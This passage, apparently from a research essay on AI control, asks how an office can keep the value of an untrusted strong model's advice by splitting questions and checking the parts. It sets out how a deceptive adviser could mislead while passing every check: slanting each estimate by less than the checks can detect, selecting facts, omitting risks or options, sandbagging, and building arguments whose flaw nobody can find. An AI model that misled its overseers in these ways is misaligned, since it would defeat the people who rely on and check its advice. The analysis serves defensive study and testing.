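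The trusted side can partly check these answers by arithmetic. If the law has a 0.8 chance of passing and the overall chance of finding staff is 0.7, then the chance of finding staff if the law passes must be between 0.625 and 0.875, and any other figure contradicts the earlier subanswers. A figure within that range is harder to check than the earlier subanswers were, because few laboratories will have recruited just after such a law passed. An office that accepts the model's figure of 0.65 is therefore trusting the model's judgment on a number that could determine the decision.

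Alternatively, people can estimate the dependence themselves. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which experience with the quantities and training in the method improved such estimates somewhat, and averaging estimates from several methods could also help. A reasonable compromise is to have the model find the relevant records and trusted people choose the estimate.

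**Bayesian networks.** A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Suppose the law and the staffing both depend on whether the government survives an election, which has a probability of 0.8. If it survives, the law passes with probability 0.95 and the office finds staff with probability 0.8. If it falls, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. These numbers reproduce the original 0.8 for the law and 0.7 for staff. With independent equipment, the chance that everything works is

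0.8 × (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.496,

so building is worth 9.6 million.

Networks require far fewer probabilities on larger problems. A full description of ten yes-or-no conditions takes 1,023 probabilities, while a network in which each condition has at most two causes needs no more than 40. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to use such networks to map dependence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They think such techniques may help.

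The saving comes from the arrows that the diagram leaves out, and somebody has to defend each omission. The network above has no arrow from the law to the staff, so it ignores the competition for engineers that the law would create. If the strong model chooses which arrows to omit, the office gives up much of the judgment it wanted to keep. The office would do better to draw the diagram itself and ask the model only for entries in the tables. Chen and colleagues cite work in which language models supplied the probabilities for networks whose structure was fixed beforehand. Even then, the entries are conditional probabilities, which are just as hard to check.

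**Grouping by source.** The office can group reports by the source of their information and count each source once. The four reports based on one interview would then count as one. This suits the scheme because people can often trace a report to its origin. LEAP applies the same idea, but the model that reads each item also identifies its source, so the model determines what counts as a repetition.

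Counting each source once can discard useful evidence. With the partly overlapping reports, keeping only one of the four would leave the odds at 3 to 1 when they should be about 15.6 to 1. Grouping answers by source also misses shared assumptions. Two salary surveys by different firms, with different respondents, may both assume that next year's demand for engineers will match this year's. Someone on the trusted side has to ask what would make several answers wrong at once and treat that possibility as a separate condition.

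**Fewer and stronger pieces of evidence.** With less evidence there are fewer links between pieces to get wrong, and a single decisive test has none. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the few most important papers from a large collection, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. They suggest having an agent instead produce a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent then tries to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new research alone, and its success measures how much the new research preserves. This gives people less to check and makes the selection testable. It doesn't help if the original papers share a mistake, since a faithful summary would preserve it.

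The office can control the selection by setting a rule before it sees any evidence, such as using the recruitment records of the five most recently opened public laboratories. If it relies on one or two results, it should check them more thoroughly than it would check one report among twenty, because it has little other evidence that could reveal an error.

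## Steering a decision with subanswers that pass every check

Dependence between the conditions can mislead an office even when its adviser is honest. An adviser that prefers one outcome can also mislead the office on purpose while passing every check. It can slant a subanswer, shifting it in the direction it favours by less than the check can detect. It can select facts, reporting only the true ones that point one way. It can also omit a risk or an option that nobody asked about. Economists have studied biased advisers for decades, and much of their theory applies to both consultants and AI models.

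### How much slanting can achieve

Suppose the adviser wants to stop the laboratory, and the office's checks can't distinguish between probabilities 0.05 apart. The adviser lowers each estimate by that amount, and the chance that all three conditions hold appears to be

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.366.

The estimated value of building falls from a gain of 4.8 million to a loss of 3.4 million, so the office declines to build. Lowering each estimate by 0.03 would have been enough to change the decision.

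The damage has a limit, however. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the honest probabilities and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the reported ones, each within e of the honest figure. The error in the product is

p₁p₂p₃ − r₁r₂r₃ = (p₁ − r₁)p₂p₃ + r₁(p₂ − r₂)p₃ + r₁r₂(p₃ − r₃).

Each term on the right is a difference of at most e multiplied by two probabilities that can't exceed 1, so the whole error is at most 3e. With n probabilities, it is at most ne. Here 3e is 0.15, or 15 million when success is worth 100 million.

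The office loses money only if the slant changes its decision. Then the true value of building and the estimated value lie on opposite sides of zero, so the true value can't be further from zero than the size of the error, and the loss is at most 15 million. The actual loss is 4.8 million, the average gain from the laboratory that the office didn't build.

Slanting can therefore flip only close decisions. If success were worth 200 million, building would be worth 49.6 million on average. The largest error would be 30 million, so no slant of 0.05 could stop the project. The limit also holds if the three numbers are conditional probabilities, since the office multiplies those the same way.

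The office has to know e to use this limit, and e may be large. Records from twenty laboratories determine a recruitment rate only to within about 0.1, so an adviser could probably shift the staffing estimate by that much without contradicting the records. When the checks differ in precision, the separate errors add up. With errors of 0.05 for the equipment, 0.05 for the law and 0.1 for the staff, the possible loss rises to 20 million. Dividing a question more finely also lets the adviser shift the result further. Ten probabilities that can each be off by 0.05 allow an error of up to 0.5 in their product.

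An adviser that slants every close decision does the office some harm each time, but it also leaves a record of forecasts that are too low. If it forecasts 0.65 for events with a true probability of 0.7, the office needs about 340 independent outcomes before the gap reaches twice its standard error. The office may have that many if it scores routine forecasts, but the adviser may slant only the forecasts that matter.

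### Why selection and omission are worse

Selection can move an estimate much further than slanting. Suppose the office starts with a 0.7 probability of finding enough staff, and ten independent facts bear on the question. Five double the odds and five halve them, so someone who knew all ten would still say 0.7. If the adviser reports only four of the facts that halve the odds, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.146, a probability of 0.13. The office confirms all four facts and concludes that building would lose 32 million on average. The adviser has moved the estimate by 0.57 without saying anything false.

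With omission, every subanswer can be exactly right. Then e is zero, so the formula for slanting gives a maximum loss of zero. But suppose the office can't get planning permission for the site, and nobody has asked whether it can. The office will build, expecting to gain 4.8 million on average, and will lose 40 million. An unlisted condition multiplies the chance of success by some number between 0 and 1, and the three subanswers contain no information about that number.

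If the office overlooks a risk of this kind, it can lose no more than it spends, but the loss from overlooking an option has no such limit. That loss is the value of the best unlisted option minus the value of the option the office chose. With the earlier figures, overlooking the chance to rent a laboratory would cost 2 million. If the unlisted option were worth 300 million, the loss would be about 295 million. A stricter check on the three subanswers would not help in either case, because a check can only test an answer that was given.

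### When a sceptical listener can force disclosure

Sometimes a listener can learn from what an adviser leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. Milgrom proved that in every equilibrium in which the buyer responds sensibly to each report, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

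For example, suppose a seller has data showing whether his product is good, average or poor. The seller of a good product will show his data, because otherwise buyers would think the product might be worse. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product is average or poor, so the seller of an average product also gains by showing his data. Only the seller of a poor product has no reason to show his, so buyers can infer from his silence that the product is poor.

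The result depends on several assumptions:

- The salesman can't lie.
- Communication costs nothing.
- The buyer knows that the salesman always wants to sell more.
- The buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

Checking the subanswers roughly satisfies the first assumption, and the second is close enough to true for a model that writes quickly. The other two fail. The office suspects that its model might mislead it but doesn't know the model's goal. The model's silence about staffing suggests bad news if its goal is to get the laboratory built, but good news if its goal is to stop it. The office also can't detect concealment. Milgrom noted that his theoretical model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody can verify that statement in the laboratory case.

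He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. Suppose the office knows that twelve comparable laboratories exist but has time to read only three records. An adviser that wants to stop the project sends the three worst, which show 20, 30 and 40 per cent of posts filled. An office that understands the adviser's motive can conclude that the other nine laboratories filled at least 40 per cent. That is correct, but much less informative than all twelve records. An office that took the three records as typical would put the average at 30 per cent.

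Even the sceptical reading can be wrong in other settings. *Selected Facts* analyses a sender who always wants a proposal accepted and chooses which fact to reveal, while the receiver wants to accept it only if its average quality is high enough. In the equilibrium best for the sender, she doesn't always reveal her strongest fact, so the receiver must allow that her case may be better than it looks.

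Rival advisers may also prompt disclosure. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

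The office doesn't know all the variables that matter, so it needs advisers with opposed interests, and it can't easily get them. It can tell one model to argue for the laboratory and another to argue against it, but both may still prefer the same outcome.

### When the listener can check only part of a claim

In Milgrom's model, everything the salesman reports is true. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, let the speaker lie and gave the listener a limited ability to check. In one of their examples, a consultant wants a project to go ahead whether or not it is good, and the person being advised can verify only a few of the consultant's claims. In the main model, the project has two aspects. The speaker knows both, and the listener can check at most one before accepting or rejecting the project.

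Suppose each aspect has a score between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the listener should accept if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than check one aspect and accept if it scores at least one half, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the speaker choose the aspect and accepts only if it scores at least two thirds, the error rate falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The self-interested speaker directs the check to the strongest evidence for the project, and the listener can allow for this by setting a higher standard.

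The listener sometimes does better by choosing at random what to check. Suppose there are three conditions, each equally likely to hold or fail, and the listener should accept if at least two hold. The speaker names two conditions that he claims hold, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which one to check. If only one condition holds, the speaker gets caught half the time. This rule is wrong in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 for the best rule without a coin.

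No rule can eliminate the errors. For example, one project might have a reliable supplier and enough staff, a second only the supplier, and a third only the staff, and only the first deserves approval. The consultants for the second and third projects can say anything the consultant for the first can. The second project passes if the listener checks the supplier, and the third passes if the listener checks the staff. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the probabilities of a mistake on the three projects must add up to at least 1.

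They also show that, with two aspects, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time. If a share δ of projects deserve approval, rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ. Checking one aspect at random catches at least half of the false claims, so it is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never more than a third.

Unlike this listener, the office can check more than one fact. But the model assumes that the listener knows which aspects matter, which combinations justify acceptance and what the speaker wants. Misjudging the speaker's aim can lead to many wrong decisions. Suppose the office uses the two-thirds rule in the first example, but the speaker secretly wants the project rejected. The speaker can get every project rejected by never claiming a high score on either aspect. Half of those projects deserved approval, so the office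 makes twice as many mistakes as it would by ignoring the speaker.

Better checks can also change what a biased adviser chooses to say. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many receivers, each of whom decides whether to pay for verification. As verification becomes cheaper, the sender's best message becomes less informative, because strong claims attract more scrutiny. The usual result for a single receiver is the opposite, so this finding may apply more to a panel than to a lone aggregator. The office can also reduce the problem by specifying the form of the answer in advance, for example by rejecting any reply about delivery times that doesn't list every order.

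### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An adviser may also support a subanswer with an argument too long for anyone to check in full. Debate was meant to handle such arguments by having an opponent point to the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

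Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range into smaller intervals, almost every interval a judge examines will contain no factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the argument looks suspicious, but they could not find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

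The judge struggles to tell the dishonest argument from an honest one, which can also be long and depend on every step. The honest argument has no wrong steps, but the dishonest one has very few. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking twenty at random finds it only 2 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

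The office has some protection because it writes the subquestions itself, so the adviser can't choose a division that hides the error. However, Barnes noted in reply to a reader that amplification has a similar problem when someone divides a task into questions that the model can't answer. The office could do this by accident. The adviser could also defend its staffing estimate with a labour market forecast built on hundreds of assumptions. The office would then do better to ask for a simpler estimate that it can check, even if an honest adviser could give a more accurate one using the forecast.

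Barnes and Christiano also describe a dishonest debater whose claims are all correct but together give a misleading impression. Under the early rules, an honest opponent had to pick one claim to dispute, and none was wrong. They then let the opponent dispute whether the answers, taken together, favour the conclusion. The office could likewise ask someone to argue that the recommendation is wrong even though all the subanswers are true.

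### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical response to the obfuscated arguments problem. In its protocol, the opponent only has to give reasonable probabilities for where the flaw might be, rather than find it.

1. One model, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into subclaims.
2. A second model, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
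3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles the matter.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true but assigns zero probability to all ten being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and objects that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither model can find.

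Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can limit the prover's average gain in this way. The computing power required rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in their formula is about 500 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits only arguments that are divided into a few subclaims at a time.

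An honest prover can win only if two further conditions hold. It must be able to correctly answer every subquestion in its own argument, and the argument must be stable, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (A July 2026 revision corrected this definition because the main theorem in an earlier version was mistaken.) For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so a 0.25 chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

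If a conclusion requires all n conditions to hold, ρ is n, the same multiplier that limits the damage from slanting. That is manageable for the laboratory's three conditions but not for a chain of a hundred. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

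The office would gain less from this protocol than a developer would. The guarantee concerns average payoffs during training, and an office that asks its question once doesn't train anything. The guarantee also requires an estimator trained to beat the prover, and it assumes the final human judgments are correct. Like the estimator, the office can still treat a long argument as weak evidence when nobody can say where it would fail.

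### Defences and their costs

One defence is to hide what each question is for, which is already part of wording the subquestions well. Even partial concealment helps. If the adviser shifts its estimates by 0.05 but guesses the right direction only 60 per cent of the time, the average slant is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01. Restoring the model to the same saved state before each question, as Guan and colleagues do, also stops it from working out the purpose by comparing questions.

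This makes an honest adviser's answers less relevant. It also makes omissions more likely, because nothing prompts a model given information only about delivery times to mention planning permission or a laboratory for rent.

Another defence, aimed at selection, is to ask for the best case on each side. In the example with ten facts about staffing, the office could request the four strongest facts for each side. The four doublings and four halvings cancel out, and the estimate returns to 0.7. There is some evidence that hearing both sides helps. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which judges heard either a debate or a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and when advisers were human, many mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

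Asking for both cases doubles the checking, and it can make an uneven question look balanced. If eight facts each double the odds of finding staff and four each halve them, the full evidence puts the probability at 0.97, but four facts from each side leave it at 0.7. The office can reduce this problem by asking each side for every fact it has and spot-checking the longer lists. A single adviser may also deliberately write a weak case for the side it opposes. Using a different model for each side helps only if at least one of them will make the case the other would leave out.

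The most direct defence against omissions is to ask several independent models what is missing. This needs much less agreement than a vote, because if just one model mentions planning permission, the office can check the point itself. If three models each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a serious omission, at least one will detect it 87.5 per cent of the time. But models share blind spots. If there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them can detect an omission, and each model still detects half of all omissions overall, the figure falls to about 68 per cent. Adding more models with the same blind spot could never raise it above 70 per cent.

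With this defence, five models that each list twenty concerns could leave the office with dozens to read, most of them trivial, and a hostile model could bury a serious concern under plausible minor ones. The office can cap the length of each list and start with the concerns that would change the decision if they were true. It also has to show these models the whole question, which conflicts with hiding the purpose. It should therefore use separate models to review the full plan, and keep them from passing information to the one that answers the narrow questions.

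## Measuring what value survives and which step limits it

Since every defence against a biased adviser has a drawback, an office that adopts enough defences could end up with advice that is safe but no better than its staff would have produced alone. The office therefore needs to measure how much of the strong model's help survives and which step loses the rest.

### Calculating retained value

Let T be the score of the trusted side working alone, U the score of the strong model's own best advice, and S the score of the scheme. Then

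retained value = (S − T) / (U − T).

The result is 0 if the scheme does no better than the trusted side alone, and 1 if it does as well as the strong model. The formula also works for scores where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

Suppose the office tests all three on several hundred forecasting questions that have since resolved. Its staff alone have a Brier score of 0.180, the strong model has 0.134 and the scheme has 0.150. Retained value is then

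(0.150 − 0.180) / (0.134 − 0.180) = 0.030 / 0.046 ≈ 0.65,

so the scheme keeps about 65 per cent of the strong model's advantage.

Retained value is negative if the procedure makes the staff's decisions worse, for instance by splitting questions they would have judged well as a whole. It is above 1 if the procedure outperforms the strong model, which can happen when the staff have information the model lacks.

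U is the hardest of the three to measure because a sandbagging model gives worse advice than it could. If the model in the example could have scored 0.120, the scheme kept only half of the model's advantage (0.030 / 0.060). The office should treat 65 per cent as an upper limit unless it is sure it has seen the model's full effort.

T has to be a fair comparison too. If the scheme takes the staff ten hours per question, T should come from staff who also spent ten hours per question, working without the model. Otherwise some of the apparent gain may come from the extra time staff spend thinking.

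The choice of score also matters. The director puts the chance of finding staff at 0.58, then moves to 0.61 after seeing the model's estimate of 0.7. If 0.7 is correct, this revision removes about 44 per cent of the director's avoidable error, as measured by the Brier score. But the retained value in money is zero, because the office declines to build at either 0.58 or 0.61, whereas at 0.7 it would have built and gained 4.8 million on average. An office that wants to know whether its decisions improve should score the decisions, although this requires more cases because most improvements in a forecast don't change a decision.

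### Testing with an honest model and a slanting one

The office should measure S at least twice, once with a model answering as honestly and as well as it can and once with a model instructed to slant its answers. The table compares three ways of using the model. The scores are invented, and U is 0.134 in all three cases.

| Use of the model | Brier, honest | Brier, slanting | Retained value, honest | Retained value, slanting |
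|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0.134 | 0.240 | 100% | −130% |
| Ignore every answer | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0% | 0% |
| Run the scheme | 0.150 | 0.170 | 65% | 22% |

A test with only an honest model would favour accepting everything. Testing with only a slanting model would measure how well the checks protect the office, but not how much good advice the office loses because of them when the model is honest.

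Whoever writes the slanting model's instructions should know the office's checks and how precise they are, and should be able to revise the instructions after seeing which attempts failed. Otherwise the test measures only resistance to clumsy slanting. Even a thorough test may miss strategies that a model with its own goals would find.

### Two tests for the bottleneck

If the scheme loses 35 per cent of the advantage, the office will want to know where. One test is to combine strong and weak subanswers with strong and weak aggregators in every pairing. Continuing the invented case, the Brier scores might be:

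| | Weak aggregator | Strong aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak subanswers | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| Strong subanswers | 0.150 | 0.140 |

The scheme, which pairs strong subanswers with a weak aggregator, scores 0.150. A stronger aggregator would improve this by 0.010, to 0.140. The strong model scores 0.134 when it answers the whole question directly, so the remaining loss of 0.006 comes from dividing the question. Aggregation is therefore the bottleneck in this example. With weak subanswers, a better aggregator would help slightly less (0.008), so the office should measure the aggregator's value with the subanswers it expects to use. Running the scheme with and without its checks would show how much they worsen the score.

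The strong-aggregator column requires a model that the experimenters know is honest, because the office would never give that job to an untrusted model in practice.

The other test is to give the aggregator perfect subanswers and measure the error that remains. If the error almost disappears, the subanswers were the bottleneck. If it doesn't, either the aggregator combines them badly or the list of subquestions is incomplete. Even a perfect aggregator's forecasts have some error, though. If the laboratory's true chance of success is 0.448, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.448 × 0.552 ≈ 0.247. The office should compare the aggregator's score with 0.247 rather than with zero.

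### The compositionality gap

An early result of the second kind comes from Press and colleagues, who in 2022 gave GPT-3 models questions that required two linked facts. The models often answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on later models. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own. For example, a model might correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 as his birth year, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Across four kinds of question, the gap fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent for the largest, with no improvement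 between the two largest sizes. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models answered nearly every individual step correctly but only 11 or 12 of 20 combined questions. A common error is to stop at an intermediate answer, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

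These tests are harsher than the aggregator's job in one respect: the model has to recall the first fact without writing it down, while an aggregator already has the subanswers in writing. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models the documents containing both facts. In up to 18 per cent of the questions a model got wrong, it had answered both subquestions correctly. When the prompt led the model through the subquestions, its score on these failures, based on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones, rose from 7 to 40 out of 100, but many answers were still wrong.

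Meng and colleagues also found that, with documents in several languages, up to a third of a model's correct final answers came with a wrong answer to the first subquestion. A correct conclusion therefore doesn't prove that an aggregator used its subanswers. Tests that supply perfect subanswers should also supply false ones to check whether the conclusion changes.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested inputs that were closer to perfect. They wrote puzzles about invented families, places and numbers, put all the facts in the prompt, and kept only the 36 of 165 cases in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered every subquestion correctly. They report that the model still got 88.9 per cent of the main questions wrong, although their results by puzzle type add up to 28 wrong out of 36, or 78 per cent. Both figures are high, but the evidence is weak because it comes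 from one small model and only 36 puzzles.

In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, which used historical dates, longer reasoning removed most of the failures. One task was to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing and two other events in chronological order. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length before answering, it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had previously got wrong despite knowing the dates. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28 per cent to scoring or formatting rather than bad reasoning.

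An office that uses a weaker model as its aggregator should therefore let it reason at length. But each of these questions has a single correct way to combine the facts, and anyone who has the dates can see how to sort them. Weighing a doubtful hiring forecast against a likely law is a different kind of task, and success at sorting dates is weak evidence that a model can do it.

### Subquestions in forecasting

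Forecasting is closer to the office's problem, because the evidence is incomplete and someone has to weigh it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, which builds AI research and forecasting tools, tested models on 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). AI agents wrote the questions, which covered subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. One model searched the web for evidence on each question, then the same model or another read the results and gave a probability.

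| Model that forecast | Model that did the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

About 29 per cent of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored about 0.207.

In the abstract, Bosse and colleagues credit the 0.134 to Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5 gathered the evidence. The first three rows use the same research, so the differences between them come only from the final step. Gemini 3 Pro made better forecasts from GPT-5's research than GPT-5 did, which suggests that GPT-5's forecasts were limited by how it weighed the evidence. However, Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, after some of the events had been decided. Bosse and colleagues put a fake earlier date in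 its instructions, but the result still depends on its training data containing no news from that autumn.

GPT-5 Mini is the table's closest example of a weaker aggregator working from a stronger model's research, and it did only slightly worse than GPT-5. Its retained value can't be calculated, because the study doesn't include GPT-5 Mini working from its own research, which would be T.

Bosse and colleagues then tested subquestions directly. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 randomly sampled questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro read these results along with the original research and made a new forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

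The improvement may come from extra, later research rather than from dividing the question. GPT-5 researched the subquestions two days after the original research, when more news was available. A fair comparison would have given the undivided question the same extra research at the same time. The improvement could also be due to chance. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4 per cent of the samples, a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

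A forecaster can lower its Brier score by better calibration or by better separating the events that happen from those that don't. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the measure of separation, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. On these figures, the whole gain came from calibration. An office might get a similar gain with less effort by adjusting the model's probabilities to fit its past record.

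An earlier study, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), found little benefit from asking models to divide a question themselves. It tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models of the time, including GPT-4o. Asking models to break an event into parts or to estimate a quantity from its components worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and 0.008 respectively, differences small enough to be chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made it clearly worse, by 0.030.

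In a second experiment, which added two reasoning models, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 prompts. One, written by expert human forecasters, asked the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then reach an overall estimate. This is close to asking the model to write subquestions, answer them and combine the answers. The prompt worsened the score by 0.023 and was the only one of the 18 with a statistically clear effect.

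The two studies are compatible if new information matters more than the format. The prompts gave the models no new information, whereas FutureSearch's subquestions made GPT-5 search the web again. Having a program do the arithmetic may also help, since LEAP improved forecasts by doing the Bayesian calculation that way. However, the models in the prompting study are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

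### Giving each role to a different model

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of strong and weak models in separate roles. One model wrote the subquestions, and another answered them and gave the final answer. The strong model was GPT-3.5 and the weak one was Vicuna-13B, both long obsolete. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Writes subquestions | Answers and combines | School mathematics | Questions about a passage | Two-part trivia |
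|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |

Using a weak model to write the subquestions lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while using one to answer them lowered scores by 22 to 37. A small model that Wu and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-3.5's subquestions did about as well as GPT-3.5 at writing them. These results are fairly encouraging for a scheme in which the trusted side writes the subquestions. However, an office that trains its trusted model by imitation should use subquestions written by people, because a model that imitates an untrusted one may learn to leave out the same questions.

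The experiment can't show whether aggregation is the bottleneck. Vicuna answered the subquestions and also combined the answers, so it may have failed at either task.

Mixture-of-Agents systems separate answering from aggregation. Several models each answer the whole question, and an aggregator writes a final answer from theirs. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) varied the aggregator while keeping the answering models fixed, then did the reverse, and reported that using several different models consistently helped. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that six answers from the single best model usually worked better than answers from a mixture.

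Their results allow a rough calculation of retained value. The aggregator was Qwen2-7B, a small general-purpose model. It combined answers from small specialist models that were better at the task. U is the specialist's score when it combined its own answers.

| Task | Aggregator alone (T) | Aggregator with specialist's answers (S) | Specialist combining its own (U) | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
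| Competition mathematics | 53.8 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 91% |
| Predicting what code does | 36.3 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 89% |

Replacing the weak aggregator with the specialist gained only 1 or 2 points. When the weak aggregator received two answers from each of three models, it scored 64.4 on mathematics and 42.9 on code. Giving it the specialist's answers instead added about 4 points on mathematics and 8 on code. On these tasks, the quality of the answers limited performance more than the aggregator did.

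That conclusion may not carry over to the scheme. The aggregator received answers to the whole question, so it could do well by copying the most common one. It also checked nothing, and the specialists were trying to answer correctly. Its 90 per cent is therefore more comparable to the earlier table's result for accepting every answer than to a result for the scheme. A specialist that slanted its answers might have misled it just as easily.

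### Pooled weaker models as a baseline

So far T has been the score of one trusted person or model. But the office could also combine several weaker models without consulting the strong one. If that works nearly as well as the strong model, the scheme adds little.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They formed 16 groups of forecasters that had answered the same questions, identified the best forecaster in each group, and tested every pair of weaker ones. Their most successful formula was a weighted sum of the two forecasts. They fitted the weights on half of the data and tested the formula on the other half.

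In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best forecaster, but someone looking back over many pairs will usually find a good one. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28.1 per cent matched or beat the best forecaster with fitted weights, and 6.2 per cent did with a simple average. An office that picked a pair at random would usually do worse than the best forecaster.

With fitted weights, 65 per cent of pairs of models scored within 5 per cent of the best forecaster, compared with 31 per cent for simple averages. In 15 of the 16 groups, at least one pair came that close even though neither model did alone. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further improvement.

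In the invented case, if the office's pooled trusted models scored 5 per cent above the strong model's 0.134, or about 0.141, the scheme's 0.150 would be worse than not using the strong model at all. With a weaker pool scoring 0.160, retained value would still fall from 65 to 38 per cent.

The baseline may be weaker in practice. Peng and colleagues used the test results to decide which forecaster was best and which were weaker. They also split the data by subquestion, so closely related subquestions could appear in both halves, which may have made the fitted weights look better than they are. A weaker model also isn't necessarily a trusted one. If the office trusts only models several generations old, its pool may be much worse than these pairs. The office should still build the best pool it can before it measures retained value, and fit the weights if it has enough resolved forecasts.

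The study also suggests that the scheme is least likely to help on questions about finance. The best forecasters had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247 on these questions, little better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and fitted pairs often matched them. When U is that close to T, there is hardly any advantage to retain, and small errors in either score make the ratio meaningless.

### What a direct test would cost

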